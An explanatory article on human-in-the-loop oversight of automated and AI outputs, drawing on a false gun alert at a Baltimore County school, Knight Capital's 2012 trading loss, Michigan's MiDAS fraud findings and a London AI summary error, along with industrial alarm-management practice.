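# Human-in-the-loop designs for AI recommendations: who must act on an output, and how errors get noticed

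## What happens between an AI output and a human action

In a "human in the loop" arrangement, an AI system assesses a case and a person decides what to do about it. The system's output may be a score, flag, alert, draft or recommendation. Radiologists work this way when software marks suspect areas on a scan, as do bank staff who review lists of unusual payments. Lawmakers treat the human role as a safeguard, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But an output has no effect until somebody acts on it, and a wrong output causes harm unless somebody notices the error in time. A false gun alert at an American school in 2025 is a good first example because officials published the times of the main events. Armed police came even though trained staff had noticed the mistake within two minutes.

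### The alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools, a Maryland district of 165 schools, introduced gun-detection software from the Virginia company Omnilert in 2023. The software searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that resemble firearms. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert's own monitoring staff review alerts that meet a set threshold before passing them to a school district. In Baltimore County, trained staff in the Department of School Safety then decided how to respond. According to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), they validate an alert and notify the police, or they cancel it and nobody takes further action. Principals and other staff also received the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

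On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was eating a bag of Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The software flagged him, and Omnilert's human monitors looked at the image and forwarded it because it "closely resembled a gun being held", a company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner. The alert reached the district at 7:04 pm. Between 7:05 and 7:06, three people reviewed and cancelled it: the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a safe-schools facilitator from the county police.

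At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, the police officer attached to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, seventeen minutes after the cancellation. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, by Tsui and Sottile, reports Allen's account that about eight police cars pulled up and officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. Officers searched and found the bag.

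The principal had not seen the cancellation. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why, and The Baltimore Banner reported its findings in November 2025. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation text. The principal reported finding the notice only after trying to contact safety staff and speaking with police, who said that officers had already cleared the grounds.

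The report the police acted on was also incomplete. It described a suspicious person with a weapon but left out the cancellation and the software's estimate of the probability of a firearm, which was 90 percent according to a lawsuit that Matthews describes. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the same police department but was bypassed when the principal called the resource officer, who called the precinct.

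Omnilert conceded a false positive but said that "the process functioned as intended". Superintendent Myriam Rogers said that the program "did what it was supposed to do" and rejected the idea of a comprehensive evaluation, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Both statements are defensible if the system means only the software and the people assigned to check it, because the software flagged a doubtful image and the reviewers resolved it quickly and correctly. They are much harder to defend if the system includes everyone who got the message. The inspector general took that wider view and, as Matthews reports, found weaknesses in school procedures that allowed staff to pass cancelled alerts to the police as possible live threats. The district had been unsure of its own rule. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had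 followed protocol, but by Thursday had clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff.

Two county councillors, Izzy Patoka and Julian Jones, criticised the district that week and called for a review of its procedures. Jones, a former fire chief who was running for county executive, told The Baltimore Banner that really bad events have "multiple failure points". A week later, after going through the incident with both agencies, he commended their response and agreed with them that staff needed retraining every year.

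The changes that followed were mostly reminders. The district added material on Omnilert alerts to its annual safety training and told administrators to take any concern to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The police department promised to remind resource officers of after-hours procedures. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff view them in the Omnilert app, where everyone sees the same format, instead of in text messages. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. Retraining alone looks inadequate, since part of the problem was a notice that a person could miss during ordinary phone use. Investigators also could not confirm that the district had held the training it said it gave before the launch, because nobody produced attendance logs.

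In November 2026 four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. Their complaint, as quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026), accuses officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district says it had a written protocol, but the harder question is whether the people holding the phones knew what it required.

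### Recipients, copied people and owners

The recipient of an output is the person or role that must act on it. At Kenwood the recipients were the district's safety staff. The principal was a copied person, someone who gets an output for information and has no duty to act on it. Their duties differed under the procedure, but both got the same alarming picture, and a principal who sees what looks like a gun on school grounds has good reason to call for help. The inspector general counted fifteen people who got the Kenwood notification, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The official timeline lists three reviewers.

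Charles County, also in Maryland, installed the same product in the same year but sends its alerts only to the security team, which shows that copying principals on alerts was a choice. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that limiting who sees alerts can prevent miscommunication. He also said that his district had had no false positives, but this is his own report about a smaller district, so it cannot establish that sending alerts to fewer people was the reason.

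An owner is the named person accountable for the whole system, including its errors and their repair. In its October statement, the district assigns the review of alerts and the call to the police but names nobody as owner. The inspector general sent the findings to the superintendent, who comes closest to filling that role. A recipient's job ends when they close an alert, but an owner has to consider in advance what a principal will do at seven in the evening with an enlarged picture and an unread cancellation.

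People can also have different roles in the system's decisions, and the most important difference is what happens if they do nothing. Some approve each output. At Kenwood, the procedure was that no call to the police would follow unless safety staff validated the alert. Others monitor a system that acts by itself unless they intervene, as a safety driver does in an automated car. Engineers often call this "on the loop" and keep "in the loop" for approval. Still others review totals. They see individual cases too late to change them, but they can work out how many alerts staff cancelled, how long that took and where the mistakes cluster. The inspector general did this from outside the district, for alerts between November 2023 and November 2025.

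Approval is the strictest of these arrangements, but it protects people only if no one can take the action without it. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports a finding that the principal in Baltimore County could contact the police without going through the approvers, and that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

### Six steps from output to action

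There are six steps between an AI output and a corrected result. The system produces the output, a channel delivers it, a recipient opens it, judges it and acts on it, and somebody corrects the result if it was wrong. A correction is also a message, so it has to be delivered, opened, judged and acted on like the alert it cancels, which makes Kenwood easier to follow.

| Step | The alert, sent to the reviewers | The cancellation, sent to the principal |
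|---|---|---|
| Produced | 7:04 pm, after a check by the vendor's staff | By 7:06 pm |
| Delivered | Yes | Yes, as a text message |
| Opened | Within two minutes | Only after police had cleared the grounds |
| Judged | No weapon | Too late to matter |
| Acted on | Reviewers cancelled the alert | The principal had already called the resource officer |
| Corrected if wrong | By the cancellation | By a police search at gunpoint |

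Every step in the middle column went well. The failure occurred at the third step in the right-hand column, and better judgement by the reviewers would not have prevented it.

For an output that rightly calls for action, the chance that the action follows is the product of the chances of the separate steps, each taken given that the step before it succeeded. With the bar read as "given", and starting from an output that the system has already produced:

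P(success) = P(delivered) × P(opened | delivered) × P(judged correctly | opened) × P(acted on | judged correctly)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 outputs call for action and 95 percent of them (950) reach the recipient. Recipients open 80 percent of those in time (760), judge 60 percent of the opened ones correctly (456), and act on 90 percent of the ones they judge correctly (about 410). Well over half of the outputs do not lead to the action they called for, even though most of the outputs that reach each step get through it.

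The multiplication also helps in deciding which step to improve. Perfect delivery would raise the result in this example only from 41 to 43 percent, whereas raising correct judgement from 60 to 80 percent would raise it to 55. The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so it can't pass 60 percent while recipients judge only 60 percent correctly. The system's own accuracy is another factor, which comes before the others. If it produced an output for only 70 percent of the cases that needed one, the share of those cases that ended in action would fall to about 29 percent.

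Each step's success rate has to be measured on cases where the step before it succeeded. Suppose a hospital tests its clinicians in a quiet room and finds that they judge 60 percent of alerts correctly. That figure belongs in the product only if it also holds for the alerts they open on the ward, perhaps late at night and with other work waiting. Steps also influence one another. Sending an alert to more people may raise the chance that somebody opens it but lower the chance that anybody acts on it. Judgement can suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking.

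Correction does not belong in the same product, because it is needed only when an output or a decision is wrong. When the output is a false alarm, success means that the recipient rejects it and that everyone who might otherwise act learns of the rejection.

### Oversight as an assigned task

Plenty of people at Kenwood could see the alert, but that alone does not count as human oversight under a definition proposed in 2026. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers who met at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce sufficiently the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and must intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that a risk calls for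 action. "Deliberate" here means that oversight "requires explicit assignment", so an organisation has to designate people for the role, train them and give the role a place in its structure.

They judge oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a demanding test. A district could truthfully report that staff reviewed every alert within two minutes, as they did at Kenwood, but the review there did not prevent the harm.

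The same authors hold that one layer of oversight is often too few, and they argue for at least three:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is an example.
- Systemic oversight looks at many cases over days or weeks and changes the system, the task or the organisation. A designer who notices that a model's performance is drifting, and retrains it, works here.
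- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order the retraining of a model.

These layers describe roles, so one person may work in several. A radiologist who overrides an output (decides against the system's recommendation) acts in real time. If they then report a pattern of similar mistakes, they also provide information for the systemic layer.

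At Kenwood the real-time layer did its assigned job. Discovering that cancelled alerts stayed active on other people's phones would have been the systemic layer's job, and requiring training records would have been the compliance layer's. A state investigation found both problems afterwards. Gaube and colleagues offer the framework, with a template for documenting who does what, as a practical starting point. They tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and found that it clarified who was responsible for what. They did not measure whether organisations that use it suffer less harm, so for now the case for it rests on argument and those four exercises.

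### False alarms, missed cases and repeated errors

A false alarm is an output that calls for action where none is needed. According to the inspector general's figures, as Matthews gives them, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software flagged in Baltimore County. Of the alerts that went on to the district, fewer than 1 percent required police notification. At these rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to about 400 alerts for the district, fewer than four of which would warrant a call to the police.

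The students' lawsuit uses the second figure to claim that more than 99 percent of alerts were false positives. That overstates the rate, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Whether an alert is false depends on the action it calls for. A realistic toy gun is a good reason to send an administrator to check, but a poor reason to send armed officers. Anyone who quotes a false-alarm rate therefore needs to say which action it refers to.

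A missed case is one that needed action but for which the system produced no output. Omnilert faces a second lawsuit over an alleged missed case. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, a 16-year-old student, at Antioch High School in Nashville, and then died of a self-inflicted wound. A student injured in the attack claims that Omnilert's software was running and failed to identify the handgun before the first shot. The complaint also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon limit detection. No court has established these claims. Reviewers can't catch a missed case by checking alerts, because the system sends them nothing to judge, so the people who find out are usually those at the scene.

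Other errors repeat across many cases. The inspector general found that Allen's hand movements, combined with the object's position and reflective surface, had triggered the alert. Such a combination can recur at any school in the district, which runs the software on more than 7,000 cameras. A reviewer who cancels the alert corrects only that case, and the software is still as likely to flag the next hand held at the same angle.

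The dispute over race at Kenwood concerns an error of this kind. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that the software picks out Black people. The inspector general found no evidence of bias, and the district stresses that the software responds to objects, not individuals. That describes its design, but software that never considers race can still raise more false alarms about one group than another, for instance if cameras show some hands and objects less clearly against their background. To find out, someone would have to compare false alerts by group across a large number of past alerts, which a person reviewing one image at a time cannot do.

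## How errors spread when nobody acts on an output

Staff cancelled the false gun alert at Kenwood, but the software remained just as likely to raise another. Such a fault keeps producing wrong results until somebody changes the system or switches it off, so the harm depends on how long the system runs as well as how accurate it is. In 2012, 45 minutes of faulty orders cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer decide fraud cases for 22 months and later reversed most of the computer's findings. In London, an AI tool's false diagnosis entered a patient's medical record and apparently led to a screening invitation before anyone questioned it.

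### Why delay multiplies harm

A simple formula gives the number of wrong outcomes:

wrong outcomes = outputs per day × share wrong × days until noticed

If a system produces 500 outputs a day and 2 percent are wrong, it leads to 10 wrong outcomes a day. These add up to 50 if somebody notices after 5 days, and to 1,800 if nobody notices for 180 days. Halving the error rate would still leave 900 wrong outcomes after 180 days, so an organisation that takes months to notice a fault may gain more from noticing sooner than from buying a better model.

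The formula assumes that every wrong output becomes a wrong outcome. If reviewers correct 60 percent of the wrong outputs, only four a day get through, and the total over 180 days is 720 wrong outcomes instead of 1,800. The formula also assumes that people stop the fault as soon as they notice it. If they take longer, wrong outcomes keep accumulating until the fault is stopped.

Copies come on top of this. Other people and systems reuse outputs: a diagnosis in a medical record can trigger an invitation, and an unpaid penalty can turn up in a credit file. Suppose that each wrong record in the example has a 1 in 100 chance of being reused on any given day. The number of copies is then roughly:

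copies = wrong records per day × chance of reuse per day × (days until noticed)² ÷ 2

The formula squares the delay because a longer delay produces more wrong records and also gives each one more time to spread. It divides by two because the average record has existed for only half the period. There is about one copy after 5 days and about 1,620 after 180 days. Over that time, the number of wrong records grows 36-fold and the number of copies almost 1,300-fold. Real records don't spread this evenly, and many are never reused, but where reuse continues, the number of copies grows faster than the number of original errors. Correcting an original record doesn't correct its copies, so somebody has to search for them, which is part of a look-back.

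### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of faulty orders

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller "child orders" and sent them to exchanges until the whole order was filled. SMARS followed fixed rules and did not use AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, described the router's failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

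The fault dated back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on the router's eight servers but missed one. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Seven servers therefore handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg, which could no longer stop when an order was full.

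In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30 am on 1 August, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions, which are shares it had sold without owning and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10 percent, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

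Signs of the fault appeared before the market opened. From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Different orders, meant for pre-market trading, triggered the emails, but the cause was the same faulty installation. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't review them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them. The chain from output to action failed after delivery, at the step of opening the message. The SEC's order doesn't identify anyone whose job was to read the emails.

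Once trading began, senior staff saw on their monitoring screen that a large volume of positions was building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the screen did not display that limit, raised no automatic alert and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. While they looked for the cause, the router stayed connected to the market. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old function active on those servers too and made the problem worse.

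Knight therefore noticed the trouble at the opening but took 45 minutes to stop it, with an average of almost 90,000 more trades each minute. Several people could have prevented or limited the loss. A second technician could have checked the installation, and a person assigned to the emails would have had almost an hour and a half to investigate. After the opening, anyone with the authority to disconnect the router could have stopped the orders without first finding the cause. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

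### The hindsight objection

In its order, the SEC concluded that the emails gave Knight "a potential opportunity to identify and fix the coding issue" before trading. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, written by a web-operations engineer on Kitchen Soap, argues that the order should not be used to explain the accident, because regulators compare what a firm did with what the rules require, and that comparison does not reveal why people acted as they did. Someone who knows the outcome can pick out the clue that mattered and wonder how anybody missed it, but people at work that morning had many things to look at and did not yet know that this one was important.

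The engineer asks whether the SEC's paragraph would read differently if there had been one email, or 10,000. The question matters because the order doesn't give the number of such messages that staff received on an ordinary morning. An extra 97 would have been much easier to miss if they usually got 2,000 than if they usually got two. Without that figure, we can't infer much from the 97 emails about whether the staff were careless.

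The wording of the messages is better evidence that Knight could have noticed the problem. Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years, so an error message naming it was odd, however many other emails arrived. But only someone who remembered Power Peg would have found it odd, and they would still have had to trace the error to the eighth server and fix it before 9:30. The SEC's description of the messages as a "potential" opportunity to fix the problem is therefore about right.

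A fair test of the objection is which safeguards a sensible person could have wanted on 31 July, without knowing what was about to break. That person would have had no reason to want a special alarm for the words "Power Peg disabled", but could have wanted safeguards that Knight already used elsewhere. Other groups in the firm had written procedures for installing code. One trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit and loss limits. The overloaded account already had its $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly generated quotes from test data. It fixed that problem but did not consider whether its systems could send other kinds of erroneous orders.

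The SEC's section on these limits contains the evidence least affected by hindsight, so the engineer is wrong to dismiss it in a single line as having little value for explanation or prevention. A limit that cuts off trading works whatever the cause, without anyone having to predict the bug or read an email. However, a limit set too low would halt legitimate trading for customers who rely on the firm.

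The engineer is more persuasive about how staff responded. Removing newly installed code is a normal reaction when something breaks after an update, and it would be harsh to blame the people who tried it. No one can write down in advance how to diagnose every fault. But staff could have followed a rule for when to disconnect without knowing the cause, and disconnecting would have given them time to find it. The objection is therefore a much better defence of the people who received the emails than of the firm, which had sent error messages to a group without making anyone responsible for them.

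### Michigan: fraud findings without a human check

Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024), the state was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis, and its auditor had found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. MiDAS was meant to find fraud and recover the money. It followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules, that the agency had written. A federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", though people often cite it as an AI failure.

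*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS handled a case. The system looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic notices and 14 if they used paper. If they didn't answer in time, the rules treated them as having committed fraud on purpose. The program couldn't determine intent, and some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even when claimants said they had not meant to give false information.

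MiDAS usually made these decisions at night and then sent the notices automatically. Claimants had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. Those who didn't appeal within 30 days got a demand for payment, and if they didn't pay, the state could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Many people were unlikely to see the questionnaire. MiDAS examined claims from the previous six years, so it wrote to people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. According to an earlier opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it sent some questionnaires to dormant online accounts and failed to send others. Kenwood's procedure required safety staff to validate an alert before anyone called the police. With MiDAS, a finding of fraud followed unless the accused person responded, so someone could be found to have committed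 fraud because a questionnaire never reached them.

A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to have the system recommend decisions for an examiner to review, and to make clear to claimants that they had to answer. The agency instead let MiDAS decide many cases by itself, and its new form did not warn claimants that failing to answer would lead to a fraud finding. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions. But CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive.

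#### How many findings were wrong

The most widely quoted error rate, 93 percent, comes from a review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported while most cases were still unexamined. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published fuller results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

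| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed | Reversals (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Altogether the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent. One person could have several findings, so this count can't be compared directly with Carr's figure of about 40,000 wrongly accused people. A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In those cases, the errors were the fraud accusation and the penalty, which could be several times the debt.

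Government Technology dates the 675-day period without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. If the computer-only cases were spread evenly over that period, there were about 60 a day, of which about 51 were wrong. If somebody had checked a sample and stopped the system after a month, there would have been about 1,500 wrong findings instead of 34,000. At an error rate of 85 percent, even a random sample of 20 cases would have contained about 17 mistakes.

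Human review probably reduced errors, but we can't tell from the table by how much. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the cases in the second row may have differed from the start. Staff could also make findings by using the same logic trees as the computer, and a person who applies a rule that silence means fraud will reach the same answer as the computer. Even with human review, a reversal rate of 44 percent is far too high.

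One source of error was wage averaging. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while benefits depended on what a person earned each week. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging spreads the $6,000 over 13 weeks, so the person appears to have earned and hidden about $460 in each week of unemployment. In an interim count of cases that had involved staff, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) found that it had originally averaged quarterly wages in 72 percent of the reversals. Averaging would create the same false appearance of fraud for anyone else who lost a job mid-quarter and then claimed benefits.

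#### Who could have stopped it

The agency's leaders had the power to stop the automatic decisions, and there were signs that something was wrong. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a FOX 17 (2016) report on the state auditor's findings. The backlog alone did not prove that MiDAS was at fault, but it was a reason to check some files. The fund that received fraud penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. An agency that wanted to catch fraud could easily have seen this growth as success. Only a check of individual cases could show whether the money came from fraud or from false accusations.

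Personal responsibility is harder to settle. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the four remaining plaintiffs' claims because the supervisors had not violated clearly established law. The agency had sent questionnaires and notices to all four plaintiffs, they had several levels of appeal, and the state took no money from them until months or years later. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

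The agency demanded that Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the four, repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty because she had not answered a questionnaire. She said she had not known about the questionnaire, and she discovered the full amount on her credit report. She also admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. A more careful person might have caught the error in time, but a public agency that sends tens of thousands of accusations has to expect many people to miss one, especially years after their last claim.

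In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases and gave the decisions to trained staff. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. The agency finished its review two years after the 2015 change and said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action ended on 29 January 2024, when a court approved a $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

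Only about 3,000 people were part of that settlement. A 2019 decision by the state's supreme court had reduced the number who were eligible (State of Michigan, 2022). By the time the settlement offered refunds, some claimants had lost homes or gone bankrupt, and Carr reports that some were still failing credit checks.

### London: a false diagnosis in a medical record

In the London case, a healthy man in his mid-20s received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the diagnosis to a summary in his records by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps doctors' practices process incoming documents. A human reviewer noticed the mistake.

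The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about the time the summary appeared. The summary described chest pain and probable angina caused by heart disease, with no mention of tonsillitis. It also stated that he had type 2 diabetes and listed medicines with their doses. It gave the document's source as "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road in "Health City", with an invented postcode.

The member of staff who reviewed the output, a medical summariser, spotted the error and began to correct it. According to Dr Matthew Noble, a representative of the National Health Service (NHS), the summariser was then distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The reviewer had opened the summary and recognised the error, so the failure came at the fifth step in the chain from output to action, acting on that judgement. Training reviewers to recognise AI mistakes would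 not have helped in this case.

Saving the wrong file put a draft's false diagnosis of diabetes on the patient's medical record. The false entry presumably led to the screening invitation, though Nolan could not confirm the connection. Someone who sends invitations to patients with diabetes has no obvious reason to doubt a diagnosis recorded by a doctor's practice. The same entry could have misled an emergency doctor choosing a treatment, with much worse results than an unnecessary letter.

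The error was discovered partly by luck. The man thought the letter was an administrative mistake, but he already had a blood test booked for the next day. The nurse there questioned the diagnosis and went through his history with him. Without that appointment, he might have ignored the letter and left the false record in place.

The summariser was the person best placed to stop the error, but the practice and the developer could have made the slip less dangerous. The practice could require staff to confirm a new diagnosis of a serious illness with the patient or a clinician before adding it to the record. The developer could add an automatic check of addresses against a list of real hospitals and postcodes, which would probably have caught "Health City".

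Noble called the incident "a one-off case of human error" and stressed that a human must review every document. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are fairly inevitable if the AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. The employee has the better argument, because a false record of this kind needs both a wrong summary and a slip by the reviewer, so the number of such errors depends just as much on the tool as on the reviewers. As an invented example, suppose a practice processes 10,000 documents, the tool gets 1 percent of them badly wrong, and reviewers let 1 percent of those through. The practice ends up with one false record. If the tool got 5 percent wrong, equally careful reviewers would let through five.

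Nobody has published a count of how often this happens. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, has since warned about AI scribes, a different tool that listens to consultations and writes the notes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that the English health service uses 27 of them. In one error Healthwatch collected, a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. In another, a summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

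Patients were often the ones who noticed the errors. They know whether they have diabetes, so they are well placed to catch a mistake like the one in London. But they can catch only what they see and understand, and the NHS employee pointed out that many elderly or less literate patients might not realise anything was wrong. A practice that waits for complaints will therefore undercount its errors, and the ones it misses may be in the records of the patients least able to challenge them.

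## Writing down the recipient, the action and the deadline

Knight Capital had not decided who should read its error messages or what that person should do. Before switching on an alarm, engineers at oil refineries and chemical plants write down who must respond to it, what that person should do and how much time they have. An organisation that plans to use AI can do the same for each kind of output. If it can't name the person, the action or the deadline, it has found a problem that is easier to fix before the system is in use.

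### What counts as an alarm

In the process industries, which include refineries and chemical plants, "alarm" has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body, publishes the main American standard, ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The standard defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response" (quoted in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*).

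This definition excludes many signals. *Alarm Management*, by the safety consultancy exida, goes through it phrase by phrase and applies it to the international standard IEC 62682 as well. The signal must be aimed at the operator, not at an interested manager or technician. It must indicate a problem, so a message that a valve has closed normally does not qualify. The operator must also have a defined response, and if they don't need to respond promptly, the condition should not be an alarm.

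EEMUA 191, a British guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, defines an alarm more loosely. As the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) quotes it, the definition ends at "abnormal condition" and does not mention a response. The difference matters little in practice. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) takes its terms from both documents and describes an alarm as a problem that requires operator action.

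The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), written for offshore oil and gas platforms, contains the rule that every alarm should require a response. But it also allows a "cognitive response", in which the operator thinks about the information and takes no physical action. If thinking is enough, almost any message could meet this rule. A safer rule for an AI output is that the response must end in a decision that somebody can record, even if the decision is to do nothing.

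Signals that fail the test can still be useful. The Directorate says alarm systems also serve as a log that engineers can later use to trace what led to an incident. An AI output that calls for no decision can likewise go into a log or a monthly report. By that test, the Kenwood alert was an alarm for the safety staff but not for the principal.

### How alarm rationalisation works

Rationalisation is the review in which a team decides whether each alarm should exist and documents the reasons. The team usually includes people from operations, process control, maintenance and safety. According to Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*, they ask whether the alarm indicates an abnormal condition, whether it requires an operator to act, and whether another alarm already covers the same condition. If the alarm passes, they set its priority and record other details. These include the cause,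 consequence and operator action, according to ISA's *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016), a technical report on applying the standard.

Suppose a team is considering a high-level alarm on a tank of flammable liquid. The tank and its figures are invented.

1. **Cause.** The outlet pump has stopped, or the outlet valve has stuck. The team also notes how the operator can confirm this, for example with a second level gauge.
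2. **Consequence of inaction.** The tank overflows and the liquid may catch fire.
3. **Operator action.** Close the inlet valve.
4. **Time available.** The alarm sounds when the liquid is 60 centimetres below the rim. The level rises by 2 centimetres a minute, so the operator has 30 minutes.
5. **Priority.** High, because the consequence is severe and the time is fairly short.

The fourth step is a simple division:

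time available = distance from alarm level to overflow ÷ rate of rise

The team has to compare the result with the time the operator needs. If it takes 5 minutes to notice and confirm the alarm and 10 to close the valve, 30 minutes is enough. If the alarm sounded 20 centimetres below the rim, the operator would have 10 minutes for a 15-minute job. The entry would look complete, but the operator couldn't carry it out in time. The team would have to set the alarm lower, find a faster action or install an automatic shut-off. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive likewise says that operators need to carry out their defined response before the condition escalates.

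Priorities help only if most alarms are ranked below the highest level. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests giving about 80 percent of alarms low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. If a plant has far more high-priority alarms than that, either the plant is very unsafe or somebody has assigned the priorities wrongly.

The right response can also change with the state of the plant. According to the Norwegian guidance, pumps are supposed to stop and pressures are supposed to fall during an emergency shutdown. Alarms about them would distract operators from the signals that matter, such as a valve that fails to close. An AI flag may need similar conditions. A warning about a sudden drop in a shop's sales is usually useful, but not when the shop has closed for repairs.

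### What Milford Haven taught

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the regulator HSE, lists several failings. The control system indicated that a valve was open when it was shut. The company had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. The control-room screens gave no proper overview, and so many alarms went off that operators responded less effectively. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

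IChemE concluded that plants should document how the operator must respond to each alarm and limit the number of alarms to what one operator can monitor. It also recommended critical high-level alarms on flare knock-out drums, the vessels that catch liquid before waste gas reaches the flare. Such an alarm should prompt staff to remove liquid fast enough to stop the drum from overfilling. Speed matters because an operator could pump out the drum as instructed and it would still overfill if liquid came in faster than it went out.

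An operator who used the control screen to confirm the valve's position would have got the same wrong answer, so an entry should specify a check that uses a separate source where possible. It must also include shutting down among the permitted actions and state clearly when to do it, because people under pressure tend to keep trying to save the operation, as Knight's staff did. Better alarm entries alone might not have prevented the explosion, since the faulty valve and the unassessed modification were separate problems.

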